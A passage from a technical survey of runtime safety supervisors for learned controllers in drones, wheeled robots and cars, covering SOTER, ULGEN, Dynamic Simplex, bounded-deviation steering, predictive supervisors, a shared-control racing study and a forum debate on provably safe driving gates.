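In one example program from Desai and colleagues, the drone's normal controller runs every 10 milliseconds, the fallback every 60 and the decision module every 150. The look-ahead is twice the check period Δ, or 300 milliseconds. For a drone flying towards a wall at 5 metres per second, this delay increases the distance needed to stop safely from 3.1 to 6.5 metres. A look-ahead of one check period plus one fallback period, 210 milliseconds, would be enough in theory and would reduce the distance to 5.4 metres. Doubling Δ is simpler and covers any fallback that runs at least as often as the checks.

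### What the proof requires

Desai and colleagues prove that a system which starts safe stays safe if its module is "well-formed". This means that it meets the following conditions:

- Both controllers run at least once every Δ, and both write to the same outputs.
- The fallback, started anywhere in the safe region, keeps the system in that region indefinitely.
- From any safe state, the fallback eventually brings the system into the safer region and keeps it there for at least Δ, so that a check is certain to find it there.
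- From the safer region, no sequence of commands can take the system out of the safe region within 2Δ.

The proof follows the system from one check to the next. While the fallback is in control, it keeps the system in the safe region. When the learned controller takes over, the system is in the safer region, so the learned controller cannot cause harm before the next check. If that check finds that harm is possible within 2Δ, the fallback still has enough time to start. The condition that the fallback eventually reaches the safer region is needed for performance, not safety, because without it the learned controller might never get control back.

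The requirement on the fallback is demanding because every state in the safe region must also be recoverable. For the drone, that region has to depend on speed as well as position, since a fast drone close to a wall is in free space but can no longer stop. Desai and colleagues describe the region as all the space without obstacles, which can't be right if taken literally. SOTER leaves the analysis of the region to other tools. For the drone, the group used the program FaSTrack to construct the fallback and another program to compute the boundary at which control should switch.

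The programmer also chooses the period Δ. A long period moves the switching boundary farther from the obstacles, so the slow fallback flies the drone through much of the space. A short period gives the learned controller more room, but control may switch back and forth more often because the boundaries for leaving and returning are close together.

### The drone experiments

The drone had to patrol a simulated city, visiting a series of points without hitting a building or running out of battery. The group assumed there was no wind, nothing in the city moved, the drone had a complete map, and its position estimates were accurate within known limits. They tested parts of the system on a real drone, a 3DR Iris, but the figures below come from simulation.

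They first flew two controllers without a supervisor. One was the standard controller of the PX4 autopilot, a widely used program for small drones, and the other had learned from data. Both followed their routes well most of the time but occasionally strayed dangerously. The standard controller, for example, overshot turns at high speed and hit obstacles.

The group then put the PX4 controller under SOTER's supervision and timed the drone on a short course. The PX4 controller alone took 10 seconds on average but could crash. The fallback alone took 24 seconds, and the supervised combination took 14, which preserved about 70% of the time saved by using PX4 instead of the fallback. The PX4 controller is a conventional program, so the result carries over to a learned controller only because SOTER treats both as black boxes.

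A second module protected the battery. Battery charge changes much more slowly than the drone's position, so the group gave this module a longer check period. At each check, it subtracted the most charge the drone could use in 2Δ from the remaining charge. If the result was less than the drone needed to land from its maximum height, the module triggered a landing. Normal flight could resume only above 85% charge, and the wide gap between the two thresholds prevents rapid switching. A third module checked planned routes for collisions, and the group tested it by deliberately putting errors into the route planner.

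Because the three modules write to different outputs, their separate guarantees all hold at the same time. This makes a large system easier to verify, because engineers can examine one module at a time. The approach does not cover cases in which one module's fallback is safe only if another module switches to its own fallback at the same moment. Desai and colleagues leave such coordinated switching to future work.

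The longest test ran for 104 hours, during which the simulated drone flew about 1,500 kilometres between random points. The unverified controllers flew the drone for more than 96% of the time. The fallbacks took over and prevented a possible failure 109 times. The drone also crashed 34 times, or about once every three hours. In every crash, the decision module had switched to the fallback, but the operating system did not run the fallback in time. If the 109 takeovers were all successful, as the description suggests, then nearly a quarter of the 143 switches needed to prevent a failure came too late.

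Desai and colleagues conclude that supervision ensured safety without sacrificing overall performance. The crashes contradict the safety claim but not the proof, which assumes that each process runs on schedule. The doubled look-ahead covers waits only up to the longest that the schedule permits, and an ordinary operating system does not guarantee that processes keep to the schedule. The group expects that a real-time operating system, which does guarantee this, would prevent such crashes. That is plausible, since all 34 had the same cause, but the experiments did not test it.

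### ULGEN: a fixed order for the check and the action

Yalcinkaya, Torfah and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on SOTER, addressed this weakness in a later framework, *ULGEN* (2023). ULGEN programs consist of processes that run asynchronously and send each other messages. On a patrol robot, for example, one process plans routes, another drives and a third watches the battery. Urgent messages, such as a request for a route to the charging station, go to the front of the queue.

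Each supervised process runs its check and its controller in a fixed order, as a single step that no other process can interrupt. When a check selects the fallback, the fallback runs immediately, so the safety condition only has to cover the time from one check to the next. On the small plant with a period of 0.1, this would put the edge of the allowed range at 0.81 instead of 0.64 if the step took no time.

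ULGEN can also handle more than two controllers. The programmer divides the whole operating range into one region for each controller and sets how many times each controller runs before the next check. A controller may leave its own region between checks, as long as it can't leave the whole operating range. In an example program, both driving controllers run every 16 milliseconds. The supervisor checks after every 10 runs of the fast controller (160 milliseconds) but only after every 50 runs of the trusted one (800 milliseconds). It makes sense to check the fast controller more often, because a late check on it can cause an accident, while a late check on the trusted one only delays the return to faster driving.

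To compare SOTER and ULGEN, Yalcinkaya and colleagues used each framework to program a simulated two-wheeled robot to drive forward and stop at a given position. Both versions stopped in time when the whole program ran on one processor thread. With two threads, which allowed processes to run at the same time, the SOTER version failed in 82 of 100 simulations and the ULGEN version in none. SOTER does not specify whether the check or a controller runs first when both are due at the same moment, so the order varied from run to run.

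The test was very simple, and ULGEN's developers wrote both programs, so 82% is not an estimate of how often other SOTER systems would fail. But the comparison shows that a supervisor's timing can depend even on the number of processor threads.

In a larger simulation, the group replaced the fast driving controller with one that ignored its inputs, turning left 20% of the time and driving forward 80%. The robot had to visit four points repeatedly without running out of charge. A search program ran 100 simulations looking for starting positions that would make the robot fail, and found none. The robot also passed all 50 simulations of a version with obstacles, forbidden areas and four other robots.

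The random controller was in charge for 46% of the steps in normal driving and 16% when the battery was low. That is good evidence that the robot's safety did not depend on the quality of the controller. It also shows that the share of steps a controller runs is a poor measure of its performance, since a controller with no skill ran almost half of them in normal driving. The same caution applies to the 96% figure from the drone simulations.

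Yalcinkaya and colleagues also tested a real wheeled robot, a Kobuki, which had to stay within 40 centimetres of an ideal path. The fast controller, which was hand-tuned rather than learned, exceeded this limit when used alone. With ULGEN, the robot stayed within the limit and finished sooner than with the trusted controller alone.

ULGEN does not remove every source of delay, because it uses the operating system's ordinary timers, which its developers consider unreliable where a missed deadline would be dangerous. The compiler also does not verify that the regions and check intervals are safe. The developers suggest starting with a check at every step and a small region for the fast controller, then gradually checking less often and enlarging the region. A setting found this way has only been tested, and the safety proof does not apply to it until someone shows that it meets the proof's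 conditions.

### Safe but stuck

SOTER's rules ensure that the learned controller gets control back, but not that the robot finishes its task. For the drone, Desai and colleagues defined the safer region as all states from which no command could cause a collision within 2Δ. Control therefore returns at the same boundary where the fallback takes over, and the only guarantee against rapid switching is that the learned controller keeps control for at least one period.

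On the small plant with Δ = 0.1, this boundary is at 0.64. Suppose a faulty learned controller always pushes outwards at full strength. If it takes over just inside the boundary, the plant reaches about 0.8 by the next check. The fallback then needs six or seven periods to bring the plant back inside the boundary, after which the learned controller takes over and pushes outwards again. This cycle repeats indefinitely without the plant leaving the safe region.

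Under a rule that considers all possible commands, a slow check can cause the opposite problem by keeping the learned controller from acting at all. If Δ is more than about 0.35 on this plant, the look-ahead exceeds 0.69 and the safer region is empty, so the fallback stays in control indefinitely.

### Making recovery repay the damage

*Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL* (Shahna, Kim and Mattila, 2026) presents a rule for handing control back that rules out such endless cycles under certain conditions. The rule is designed for a 6,000-kilogram wheeled robot that has to drive to a given point. The learned controller is a large table, trained by trial and error and then frozen. It divides the robot's distance from the goal, direction, speed and rate of turn into intervals, and lists an acceleration command for each combination. The fallback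 is a conventional controller that turns the robot towards the goal and then drives it there, adjusting to disturbances such as wheel slip.

The supervisor judges each learned action by its effect on a quantity called storage, which measures how far the robot is from finishing and is zero at the goal. If storage has not fallen by enough after a step, the supervisor rejects the step and starts the fallback. By then the robot has already carried out the action, and storage may have gone up. Shahna and colleagues call this increase a debt.

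A check after the action is acceptable only if one bad step can't do irreparable damage. Before the robot runs, the designers have to examine each combination of intervals in the table, for every state it contains and every expected disturbance. Each possible result must be the goal, a state from which the learned controller can continue, or a state from which the fallback can recover. If any result fails this test, the designers remove the combination from the allowed range. Here too, a late check narrows the range, because a longer step gives the robot more time to reach a state that fails the test, so more combinations are removed.

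The designers also calculate the largest debt that one rejected step can create. When the fallback takes over, the supervisor records the current storage, which already includes the debt. It returns control only when all of the following are true:

- The robot is in a state that is allowed for the learned controller and from which the fallback could take over again.
- The fallback has been in charge for a minimum number of steps.
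- The storage has fallen below the recorded value by a fixed repayment, which must be larger than the largest possible debt.

Suppose the largest debt is 0.5, the repayment is 0.7, and the fallback takes over at a storage of 10. The fallback has to bring the storage down to 9.3 before the learned controller can return. Every accepted step then lowers the storage further, and the next rejected step can raise it by at most 0.5, so the next recovery starts at 9.8 or less. Each recovery therefore starts at least 0.2 lower than the one before, and the supervisor will start the fallback at most 51 times before the robot reaches the goal. If the repayment were only 0.3, the next recovery might start at 10.2, and the robot could get further from its goal with every cycle.

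In general, with a highest possible storage of V, a repayment of R and a largest debt of D, the number of recoveries is at most

1 + V/(R − D)

rounded down to a whole number. A larger repayment lowers this limit but keeps the fallback in charge for longer each time. It may also be impossible to achieve from some states, for instance when the robot is so close to the goal that it would arrive before it had repaid the debt.

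### Simulations and trials with the heavy robot

Shahna and colleagues compared supervisors with and without the repayment rule in 20 simulated runs each, using the same starting positions and disturbances. The robot reached the goal in all 20 runs with the rule and in 18 without it. The two unsuccessful runs ended because the software found no permitted way to continue. This does not necessarily mean there was a physical danger.

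The learned controller and the fallback also reached the goal in all 20 runs when each drove alone. The simulations therefore do not show that this robot needed a supervisor, and a difference of two runs is too small to show that the repayment rule helps. The rule did reduce switching. Without it, the supervisor returned control 796 times, about 40 per run, and 742 of those returns came before the fallback had repaid enough. With it, the supervisor returned control 320 times, about 16 per run, always after full repayment. Shahna and colleagues say the absence of early returns confirms that the software enforced the rule, and they claim no performance gain from it.

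They then ran 24 trials with the real robot on asphalt and soft ground. Cameras on the robot provided a new position estimate 20 times a second. Every 50 milliseconds, the supervisor chose between the two controllers and held the selected acceleration command until the next decision. A control loop running 1,000 times a second made the wheels follow the resulting speed. The fallback took control eight times, and each time it completed the repayment and returned control to the learned controller.

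The fast loop follows whatever speed it receives, so it does not shorten the enforcement delay. It carries out a bad command for 50 of its cycles before the supervisor can react. At 2 metres per second, the robot would move 10 centimetres in that time. The proof covers the states at the beginning and end of each 50-millisecond step but not the learned controller's path between them, so it would not rule out a brief collision during a step.

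Eight successful returns are encouraging but few. If the true success rate were only 69% and the attempts were independent, eight out of eight would still happen about one time in twenty. The trials also do not confirm the guarantee. Its proof requires exact knowledge of the robot's state and a full set of verified calculations for the table, the fallback and the expected disturbances. The robot had only estimates of its position, and Shahna and colleagues state that their experiments did not verify these conditions. The experiments did show that the switching mechanism runs on a heavy machine at the intended speed.

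### Planning when to hand control back

In *Dynamic Simplex*, Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2023) consider SOTER's rule for returning control too conservative because it requires every state that either controller could soon reach to be safe. Their supervisor for a self-driving car instead estimates whether returning control is likely to be worthwhile.

The supervisor uses a fast method to take control away from the learned controller and a slow one to give it back. To decide on a takeover, it uses a small neural network that predicts the average speed and the chance of a collision under each controller, then picks the controller with the better score. The network was trained on 164 hours of simulated driving. To decide on a return, the supervisor uses a tree search, which simulates many possible futures and concentrates on the choices that have looked best so far. These futures include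 changes in weather and traffic, camera faults and later switches between the controllers. A penalty for repeated switching applies only to returns, so it can never make a takeover less likely.

Fixed rules allow the car to switch back to the learned controller on main roads, overpasses and motorways, but not at intersections, on roundabouts or during lane changes. Before the switch, the learned controller runs briefly without driving the car so that it can catch up with the current situation.

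The tree search takes about 0.9 seconds with 500 simulated futures. This would be far too slow for a takeover, but the fallback drives the car while the search runs. With only 100 futures, the search took 0.4 seconds, but the supervisor switched more often and the safety score fell slightly. With 2,000, it took 3 seconds and the trips were longer than with 500. If conditions change during a search, the supervisor restarts it.

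Luo and colleagues tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, with 30 runs on each track. On a track through a tunnel and a city, the median time was 85 seconds with the learned controller alone and 186 with the fallback alone. It was 146 seconds with a supervisor that never returned control, 117 with one that used the quick score to decide on returns, and 106 with one that used the tree search. When all the sensors worked, the supervisor with the tree search made roughly half to two thirds as many returns as the one with the quick score on each of the four tracks reported. With a permanently blocked camera, it made slightly more on two of the tracks.

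These results do not guarantee safety. The fallback was the simulator's autopilot, which finished none of its 30 runs when it drove alone on a suburban track. The supervisor that never returned control also failed all 30. SOTER's proof would not apply to such a fallback, but a planner can learn on which roads the fallback performs badly and avoid relying on it there. The planner's decisions still depend on how accurate its simulated futures are, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can verify their method the way engineers verify a conventional Simplex system.

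The three rules for returning control guard against different failures. SOTER's rule prevents a return from which the learned controller could cause harm before the next check has taken effect, but it doesn't take earlier returns into account. The repayment rule for the heavy robot records where the last recovery started and prevents a series of returns that makes no progress. Dynamic Simplex plans further ahead than either and can delay the return until a better moment, such as after the car has left a junction, but it allows some estimated risk of collision in exchange for speed. A designer could use SOTER's test to decide which returns are permitted and a planner to choose among them. The fallback is in control during both calculations, so the extra computing time would reduce performance but not safety.

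## Car steering: limits on how far a command may depart from a safe one

The supervisors for the pendulum, the drone and the heavy robot switch between two controllers. A steering command is a single number, so a car's supervisor can instead limit how far the learned controller's angle departs from a safe angle, which a trusted controller computes at every moment. Balázs Németh, Péter Gáspár and colleagues at the Institute for Computer Science and Control in Budapest have developed several designs based on this idea.

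Németh and Gáspár divide the requirements on a car into two groups. Primary requirements, such as safety and stability on the road, must always hold. Secondary ones, such as comfort and low energy use, may be relaxed in an emergency. A learned controller can pursue both groups, but without proof that it will meet either. Németh and Gáspár therefore run it beside a robust controller, which is designed to meet its requirements despite any disturbance up to a stated size. The robust controller guarantees only the primary requirements. It uses only the car's own sensors, so losing the internet connection may worsen the learned controller's performance but does not affect the guarantee.

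### A safe command plus a bounded difference

In the design that Németh, Fazekas and colleagues (2023) present in *LPV-based Control Design with Guarantees*, the steering angle sent to the car is

u = ρL·uK + ΔL

Here uK is the robust controller's command, ρL is a factor that scales it, and ΔL is an added difference. The supervisor chooses ρL and ΔL, each from a fixed range. The learned controller's command, uL, affects the steering only through this choice. For each command, the supervisor solves the following problem:

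minimise (ρL·uK + ΔL − uL)²

subject to e ≤ emax, with ρL and ΔL in their ranges

The applied command is therefore as close to the learned one as the limits permit. Engineers call the problem of minimising a squared quantity within limits a quadratic programme. The supervisor predicts the car's position a short time ahead from its speed, heading and steering angle, and e is the distance from that position to the nearest point on the path.

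Lelkó, Németh and colleagues (2023), in *Integration of Robust Control with Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Vehicle Motion*, drop the scaling factor, so the command is the robust one plus ΔL. They also apply the rule to the car's target speed. The safe speed in a bend is the highest at which the tyres can hold the car on its path, and the learned controller may depart from it by a limited amount.

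### One steering command through the rule

In Lelkó and colleagues' tests, the steering angle could differ from the robust one by up to 0.25 radians (14 degrees) either way, and the target speed by up to 0.3 metres per second. Suppose the robust controller's command is 0.10 radians to the left. The result depends on the learned command and on the prediction:

- If the learned command is 0.30, the difference is 0.20. This is within the bound, so the command passes unchanged.
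- If the learned command is 0.50, the difference is 0.40. The supervisor adds only 0.25 to the robust command, and the applied angle is 0.35.
- If the learned command is 0.50 but any angle above 0.20 would take the car too far from its path, the supervisor adds 0.10 and the applied angle is 0.20.
- If no angle in the range keeps the predicted error within its limit, the supervisor adds nothing. The car steers at 0.10 and slows down as much as it can.

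With a scaling factor between 0.8 and 1.2, the largest possible angle in this example would be 0.37 instead of 0.35. Scaling makes more difference when the robust command is large, as in a sharp bend.

Solving the full problem takes time, so Lelkó and colleagues first check whether the learned command would keep the predicted error within its limit. If it would, the supervisor only clips the difference between the learned and robust commands to the permitted range, which takes almost no computation. They expect this shortcut to be enough most of the time. It has a small gap, because the supervisor tests the learned command but may apply a clipped one. The clipped command lies between the learned and robust commands, so it should normally be acceptable if both are, but the shortcut does not test the robust command.

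### Why the guarantee does not depend on the learned controller

In the proof, the learned controller counts as a disturbance, like a gust of wind that pushes the car sideways. The designers don't know ΔL in advance, but they know its range, and they design the robust controller for the worst sequence of values in that range. The robust controller therefore needs no redesign when the learned controller changes.

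Németh and colleagues design the robust controller with a linear parameter-varying (LPV) model, whose equations of motion are linear but have coefficients that change with the car's speed. An optimisation program then searches for the controller that minimises γ, the worst-case ratio of the size of the output to the size of the disturbance, where each size is measured by adding up the signal's square over time. The output consists of the distance from the path and the steering angle, and the disturbance consists of changes in the path and ΔL.

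This kind of guarantee limits the total error, not the largest error at any one moment. The explicit limit on distance, emax, comes from the supervisor's prediction, which covers only a short time ahead and depends on a simplified model of the car. The claim that the car stays near its path is therefore weaker than the claim that the steering remains stable.

The method has an advantage if the supervisor runs late, because the design allows for every ΔL in the range, including an outdated one. If the supervisor missed a deadline, the car could add the last difference to a fresh robust command and remain stable. The limits on ΔL would still have to apply to every command, and the prediction of e would be out of date. The Budapest group did not test this case, but the design suggests that the optimisation could run asynchronously with a synchronous limit on commands, the combination described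 in the drone section.

### What wider bounds do to the proof

Lelkó and Németh (2025), in *Safe Robust Framework for Reinforcement Learning-based Control of Indoor Vehicles*, use a design simple enough to show the cost of wider bounds. The robust controller steers back in proportion to two errors: the distance x from the centreline and the difference ψ between the car's heading and the track's direction. On a straight track with small angles, the car obeys

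x′ = vψ and ψ′ = (v/l)·(ΔL − P₁x − P₂ψ)

where v is the speed, l is the distance between the axles, and P₁ and P₂ determine how strongly the controller corrects each error. Lelkó and Németh show that the steering is stable if the car moves forwards and both P₁ and P₂ are positive. A bounded ΔL then produces a bounded error, but the bound on the error could still be wider than the track.

Suppose the learned controller always pushes to the left with the largest permitted difference, Δmax. The car drifts left until the correction cancels the push, which happens at

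x = Δmax/P₁

If P₁ is 1 radian per metre, a bound of 0.05 radians allows an offset of 5 centimetres, and a bound of 0.25 allows 25 centimetres. If P₂ is also large enough to prevent overshoot, no sequence of differences within the bound can push a car that starts on the centreline further than that, so doubling the bound doubles the worst error. With 20 centimetres to spare on each side, the proof would cover a bound of 0.20 but not one of 0.25.

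Doubling P₁ would halve the offset, but the robust controller would then steer twice as hard for the same error and reach the steering limit sooner. On the small car in these tests, that limit is 0.35 radians either way. As with the pendulum's ellipsoid, the proof holds only until the command reaches this limit.

Designers therefore have to compromise when they set the range. Németh and colleagues note that a wide range makes the robust controller more conservative, while a narrow one improves its proven performance but limits how much the learned controller can improve the driving. As the range shrinks to zero, the car drives almost exactly as it would under the robust controller alone.

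### Tests in simulation and on a small car

Lelkó and Németh compared lap times on a simulated track. The robust controller took 28.4 seconds, the learned one 22.2 and the supervised combination 22.7. The combination kept about 92% of the time the learned controller saved over the robust one. The learned controller drove close to the edges of the track, while the combination followed a similar but safer line.

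In Lelkó and colleagues' simulation, which also supervised speed, the learned controller alone finished in 59.95 seconds and the supervised one in 62.55, about 4% slower. The learned controller alone exceeded the permitted distance from the centreline in three places, while the supervised one stayed within it throughout.

They then tested the controllers on an F1TENTH, a small model racing car, on a track that the learned controller had not seen in training. Without the supervisor, the car completed one lap and left the track on the second. With the supervisor, it completed both laps, but each took 9.5% longer because the supervisor slowed it in corners. Lelkó and Németh report the same outcome and percentage, so this is probably one experiment described twice. In another test, at 1.5 metres per second, the learned controller left the track at the same end almost every time, while the supervised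 car did not leave it. These trials show that the method works on a real vehicle, but the published results are too few to estimate how often it would fail.

To test the effect of changing the network, Németh and colleagues trained two networks to imitate drivers on a simulated route of about 25 kilometres through Budapest. One network learned from a restrained driver and the other from an aggressive one, and each then assisted an aggressive simulated driver. The car's offset from the driver's own path had a standard deviation of 20 centimetres with the restrained network and 7 centimetres with the aggressive one. With either network, the car stayed within 1.62 metres of the intended path on one side and 1.49 metres on the other, the same range as for the driver alone. An error of 1.6 metres is still large for a city lane.

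In another simulation, a parked car suddenly pulled out and the human driver had no time to react. The network's steering command was too weak to avoid a collision, because its training data contained no sudden swerves. The supervisor strengthened the command, and the car avoided the obstacle by following a new path around it. This kind of supervisor can therefore strengthen a command that is too weak as well as limit one that is too strong. However, the steering guarantee does not cover detecting the obstacle or choosing the new path.

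### A supervisor that looks for a safe continuation

A command can be safe even if it is far from the robust controller's choice. For example, a car can often pass an obstacle on either side, but if the robust controller would pass on the left, a rule that keeps the steering close to its choice may exclude passing on the right. The supervisor in *A Safe Control Architecture Based on a Model Predictive Control Supervisor* (Nezami, Männel and colleagues, 2022) accepts any command after which it can still find a safe way to continue, however far that command is from the robust controller's choice.

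The supervisor uses model predictive control, a method that repeatedly plans a short sequence of commands. Every 0.1 seconds it goes through the following steps:

1. It predicts where the car would be after the proposed command.
2. From there, it searches for ten further commands that keep the car clear of obstacles and within its steering and acceleration limits.
3. If it finds such a sequence, it lets the proposed command through and stores the first command of the sequence as a backup.
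4. If no such sequence exists, it rejects the proposed command and applies the backup stored in the previous step. A second predictive controller then takes over the car.

The search can end with proof that no solution exists, which Nezami and colleagues call a certificate of infeasibility. For example, there is no solution if the car must move 2 metres sideways within a second to clear an obstacle but its steering limits allow at most 1.5 metres. Because the model and its limits are linear, a solver can detect such contradictions even among many requirements. A failed search by trial and error would not prove that no solution exists, since the program might have missed one.

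The proof applies to the linear model, not the real car. To allow for the difference, Nezami and colleagues simulated one step from many starting states with both the linear model and a more realistic one. They used the differences in sideways position to choose a safety margin, and the supervisor enlarges every obstacle by that margin. The controller that takes over uses the obstacles' original size, which leaves it room to manoeuvre.

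Nezami and colleagues judge the margin by comparing the warning time with the reaction time needed to take control. The warning time runs from detection until the car would have become unsafe. If it is shorter than the reaction time, a collision becomes unavoidable, and if it is longer, the supervisor interrupts the driver too early.

Nezami and colleagues simulated 64 cases, combining eight paths with eight speeds from 5 to 20 metres per second. In every case, a conventional path-following controller was steering towards an obstacle. The supervisor always detected the danger. It took control between one and four steps before the last possible moment, where one step would have been ideal, and usually 1 to 2 metres before the point of no return. Since every case was dangerous, the simulations did not measure how often the supervisor would interrupt safe driving. The paper gives only one example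 of a safe manoeuvre in which it did not intervene.

The plan also covers only one second. At 20 metres per second, the car travels 20 metres in that time but needs 33 metres to stop under the simulation's braking limit. It could therefore have a safe plan for the next second and still be unable to stop for an obstacle just beyond the planned path. Nezami and colleagues define a safe state as one from which the car can remain safe indefinitely, but the ten-step search does not establish this, and they leave a mathematical guarantee to future work. The Budapest design needs less computation because its designers handle the car's dynamics mainly in advance, but it restricts how far a command can depart from the robust one.

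### Small early corrections and last-moment overrides

The Lübeck supervisor leaves the driver alone until safe options are about to run out, then takes over completely. A supervisor could instead make small corrections earlier. In *Safety with Agency* (2025), Oh, Lidard and colleagues at Princeton University and the Toyota Research Institute compared the two approaches by having people drive a simulated BMW racing car around the Silverstone circuit with one opponent.

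Both supervisors used the same estimate of safety, which a neural network had learned over three weeks of simulated driving. The estimate V predicts the smallest distance the car will have from the track's edge or another car if it takes the safest actions from now on. A related estimate, Q, gives the same prediction for a car that first carries out a particular command. The last-resort supervisor took over the steering, throttle and brakes when V reached zero. The smoother one applied the command closest to the driver's that satisfied

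Q ≥ γV

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, for example, a predicted margin of 2 metres may shrink to no less than 1.8 in one step, and a margin of 0.2 metres to no less than 0.18. The car can still approach the edge, but ever more slowly. This rule measures distance from the driver's command, while the Budapest design limits the distance from the robust controller's command.

Of the study's 83 participants, 29 drove with the smooth supervisor, 29 with the last-resort one and 25 with none. All drove for five minutes without help, then ten minutes under their group's condition, then another five without help. Before the second session, the researchers told everyone that they might receive help, so that expecting it would not affect only some groups. After each session, the drivers rated their confidence, sense of control, smoothness and satisfaction.

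| Outcome in the second session | Smooth supervisor compared with last-resort supervisor |
|---|---|
| Share of time with interventions | 30.3% against 19.7% |
| Average size of the change to the driver's command | 0.184 against 0.305 |
| Incidents off the track and collisions | Fewer, but not significantly |
| Jerk (sudden changes in acceleration) | Significantly lower |
| Drivers' sense of control, smoothness and satisfaction | Significantly higher |

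The smooth supervisor also significantly reduced off-track incidents compared with no supervisor, but did not significantly reduce collisions. Oh and colleagues suggest this is partly because they did not train the system for opponents who deliberately cause crashes, since that training would have made overtaking impossible. Lap times did not differ significantly among the groups.

Drivers felt more in control with the smooth supervisor even though it intervened more often, which is good evidence against using the number of interventions to measure how much a supervisor interferes. With a learned driver, the sense of control no longer matters, but an abrupt change in steering could still make passengers uncomfortable. It could also put the car in a situation not covered by the driving network's training, and small corrections might avoid that.

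The supervisor may be less smooth with a learned controller than with a human driver. Oh and colleagues expected smoothness partly because people can turn a wheel or press a pedal only so fast, and the corrected commands stay close to theirs. A network has no such physical limit, and if its commands jump about, a supervisor that follows them closely will pass on much of the jumping. A network with fixed parameters also cannot get used to a supervisor during a session, as people can, although developers can train one with the supervisor in place.

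The study does not establish that either supervisor is guaranteed to be safe, because both relied on an unverified learned estimate. Oh and colleagues warn that drivers may come to depend on the help and fail to develop their own skills. In *AI Co-Drivers Shouldn't Drive You Off the Track*, a summary for Princeton's AI laboratory, d'Oleire Uquillas sees similar uses in surgical robots and drones. The racing results make this plausible, but the safety estimate would have to be learned again for each machine.

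### The dispute over gating self-driving cars

*Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes putting a gate of code proven correct around a car's AI driving system. The gate would block any command that breaks the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical description of what a car must do, such as keeping a safe distance, to avoid causing an accident. Engineers would combine the gate with a verified operating system and sensors with known failure rates.

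One commenter objected that such a gate would either restrict the AI too much for the car to drive well or allow actions that nobody had proven safe. The post's author agreed that this was the hardest part of the proposal but did not think it unsolvable. He replied that the right-of-way rules are simple once the car has recognised that they apply, and that a short distance formula covers lane changes. Otherwise, he said, the gate would mostly need to limit speed. Another commenter supported the idea, provided people can state precise, coarse safety criteria for the gate to enforce.

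The steering experiments answer the first half of the objection for a simple case. On Lelkó and Németh's simulated track, supervision added only half a second to a lap of about 22 seconds, but their proof covers only steering around a known track without traffic. The Lübeck supervisor handles an obstacle in a known position without a full proof, and the racing supervisors handled another car using an unverified estimate. None of these systems combines good driving in traffic with proof that every permitted command is safe. The objection therefore still stands for ordinary roads, where a gate that does both is an unsolved problem but has not been proved impossible.

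Commenters also disputed what RSS proves. The post originally claimed that if all cars followed the rules, they would "only have accidents if their sensors are incorrect". A critic pointed out that a car with perfect sensors could still misjudge its braking distance on a slippery road or misunderstand the road's layout. He also objected that the proof assumes pedestrians follow the rules. The author replied that RSS does require caution near pedestrians. For example, a car on a residential street must be able to stay at least 50 centimetres from a pedestrian even if it accelerates during its reaction time before braking. He nevertheless changed "have" to "cause" in the claim and added exceptions for pedestrians who jump into the road and other unavoidable events.

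He defended this narrower claim by arguing that no car can prevent every collision, because a person can always step out too late for the car to stop. Another commenter doubted that engineers could define fault precisely enough. If a car slides on oil from an overturned lorry, the lorry driver might be responsible, and if it slides on ice, the city might be responsible for not salting the road. Engineers building a gate that enforces rules about fault would have to decide such cases, and their decision might still leave the passengers in danger.

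Tom Dietterich, another participant, argued that nobody can prove a car safe in an open world, because the car would need to know exactly when it had met something new. Animals, small children and people on new kinds of vehicle can move in ways the car's designers did not expect. He proposed calling the goal "provable safety modulo assumptions", stating every assumption, and measuring progress by how far engineers can reduce them. The author agreed and added "modulo assumptions" to the title.

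## A truck, a race car and a computer system: training with the supervisor in place

A steering network trained without a supervisor has not learned the supervisor's limits. If cutting a corner saved time in training, the network will steer to cut it on every lap, and the supervisor will push the car back each time. The car stays on the track but may lose time by swerving between the network's line and the supervisor's, which control engineers call chattering.

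One remedy is to train the network with the supervisor in place, so that it learns to work within the limits. Between 2017 and 2022, researchers tried this with a simulated truck, a small race car and a simulated computer system. All reported good performance under supervision, but their comparisons did not show how much of it came from the supervisor. Experiments since 2024 have tested the supervisor's contribution more directly.

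### Control barrier functions in one dimension

The truck's supervisor uses a control barrier function, b, which is positive at safe states, zero at the edge of the safe region and negative beyond it. (The barrier certificates in the pendulum section have the opposite sign.) The supervisor permits only commands that satisfy

b′ ≥ −κb

where b′ is the rate at which b changes and κ is a positive constant. Far from the edge, b is large and may fall quickly. At the edge, b is zero and may not fall at all. If a disturbance has pushed the plant over the edge, b is negative and has to rise.

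Take the small plant x′ = x + u again, with commands between −1 and 1, and let the upper edge be 0.9. Then b = 0.9 − x, and the condition becomes

u ≤ κ(0.9 − x) − x

| State x | Highest permitted u for κ = 1 | Highest permitted u for κ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 1 (no restriction) |
| 0.5 | −0.1 | 1 (no restriction) |
| 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |

With κ at 1, the supervisor restricts the learned controller even near the centre, while with κ at 5 it intervenes later and more abruptly. The larger κ also requires more frequent checks. If x is 0.8 and the supervisor with κ at 5 holds its command of −0.3 for 0.2 time units, x reaches 0.91, which is past the edge. With κ at 1, x would reach only 0.82 in the same time.

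Designers also have to make sure that a suitable command always exists. If they put the edge at 1.2, the condition would require a command of −1.2 there, which is more than the motor can deliver.

A barrier certificate describes what happens under one fallback controller, whereas a control barrier function only requires that some available command keeps the plant safe. The supervisor can therefore clip a forbidden command instead of switching controllers. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), engineers combine such supervisors with learned controllers in training and in operation.

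### A truck that learned from safe trajectories

*Enhancing the performance of a safe controller via supervised learning* (Chen, Hereid and colleagues, 2017) uses a control barrier function to keep an articulated truck in its lane at 20 metres per second. The truck had to stay within 0.3 metres of the lane's centre and roll no more than 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) in gentle bends and strong side winds.

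The learned controller, called the student, learned from computed examples rather than by trial and error. An optimisation program first computed about 92,000 short trajectories from different starting conditions. Each one had to bring the truck towards the centre of the lane, avoid harsh steering and satisfy the barrier condition. A neural network then learned to produce a similar trajectory from the truck's current state and the curvature of the road, and a conventional controller steered along it. Because a network only approximates its examples, the supervisor still checked every steering command.

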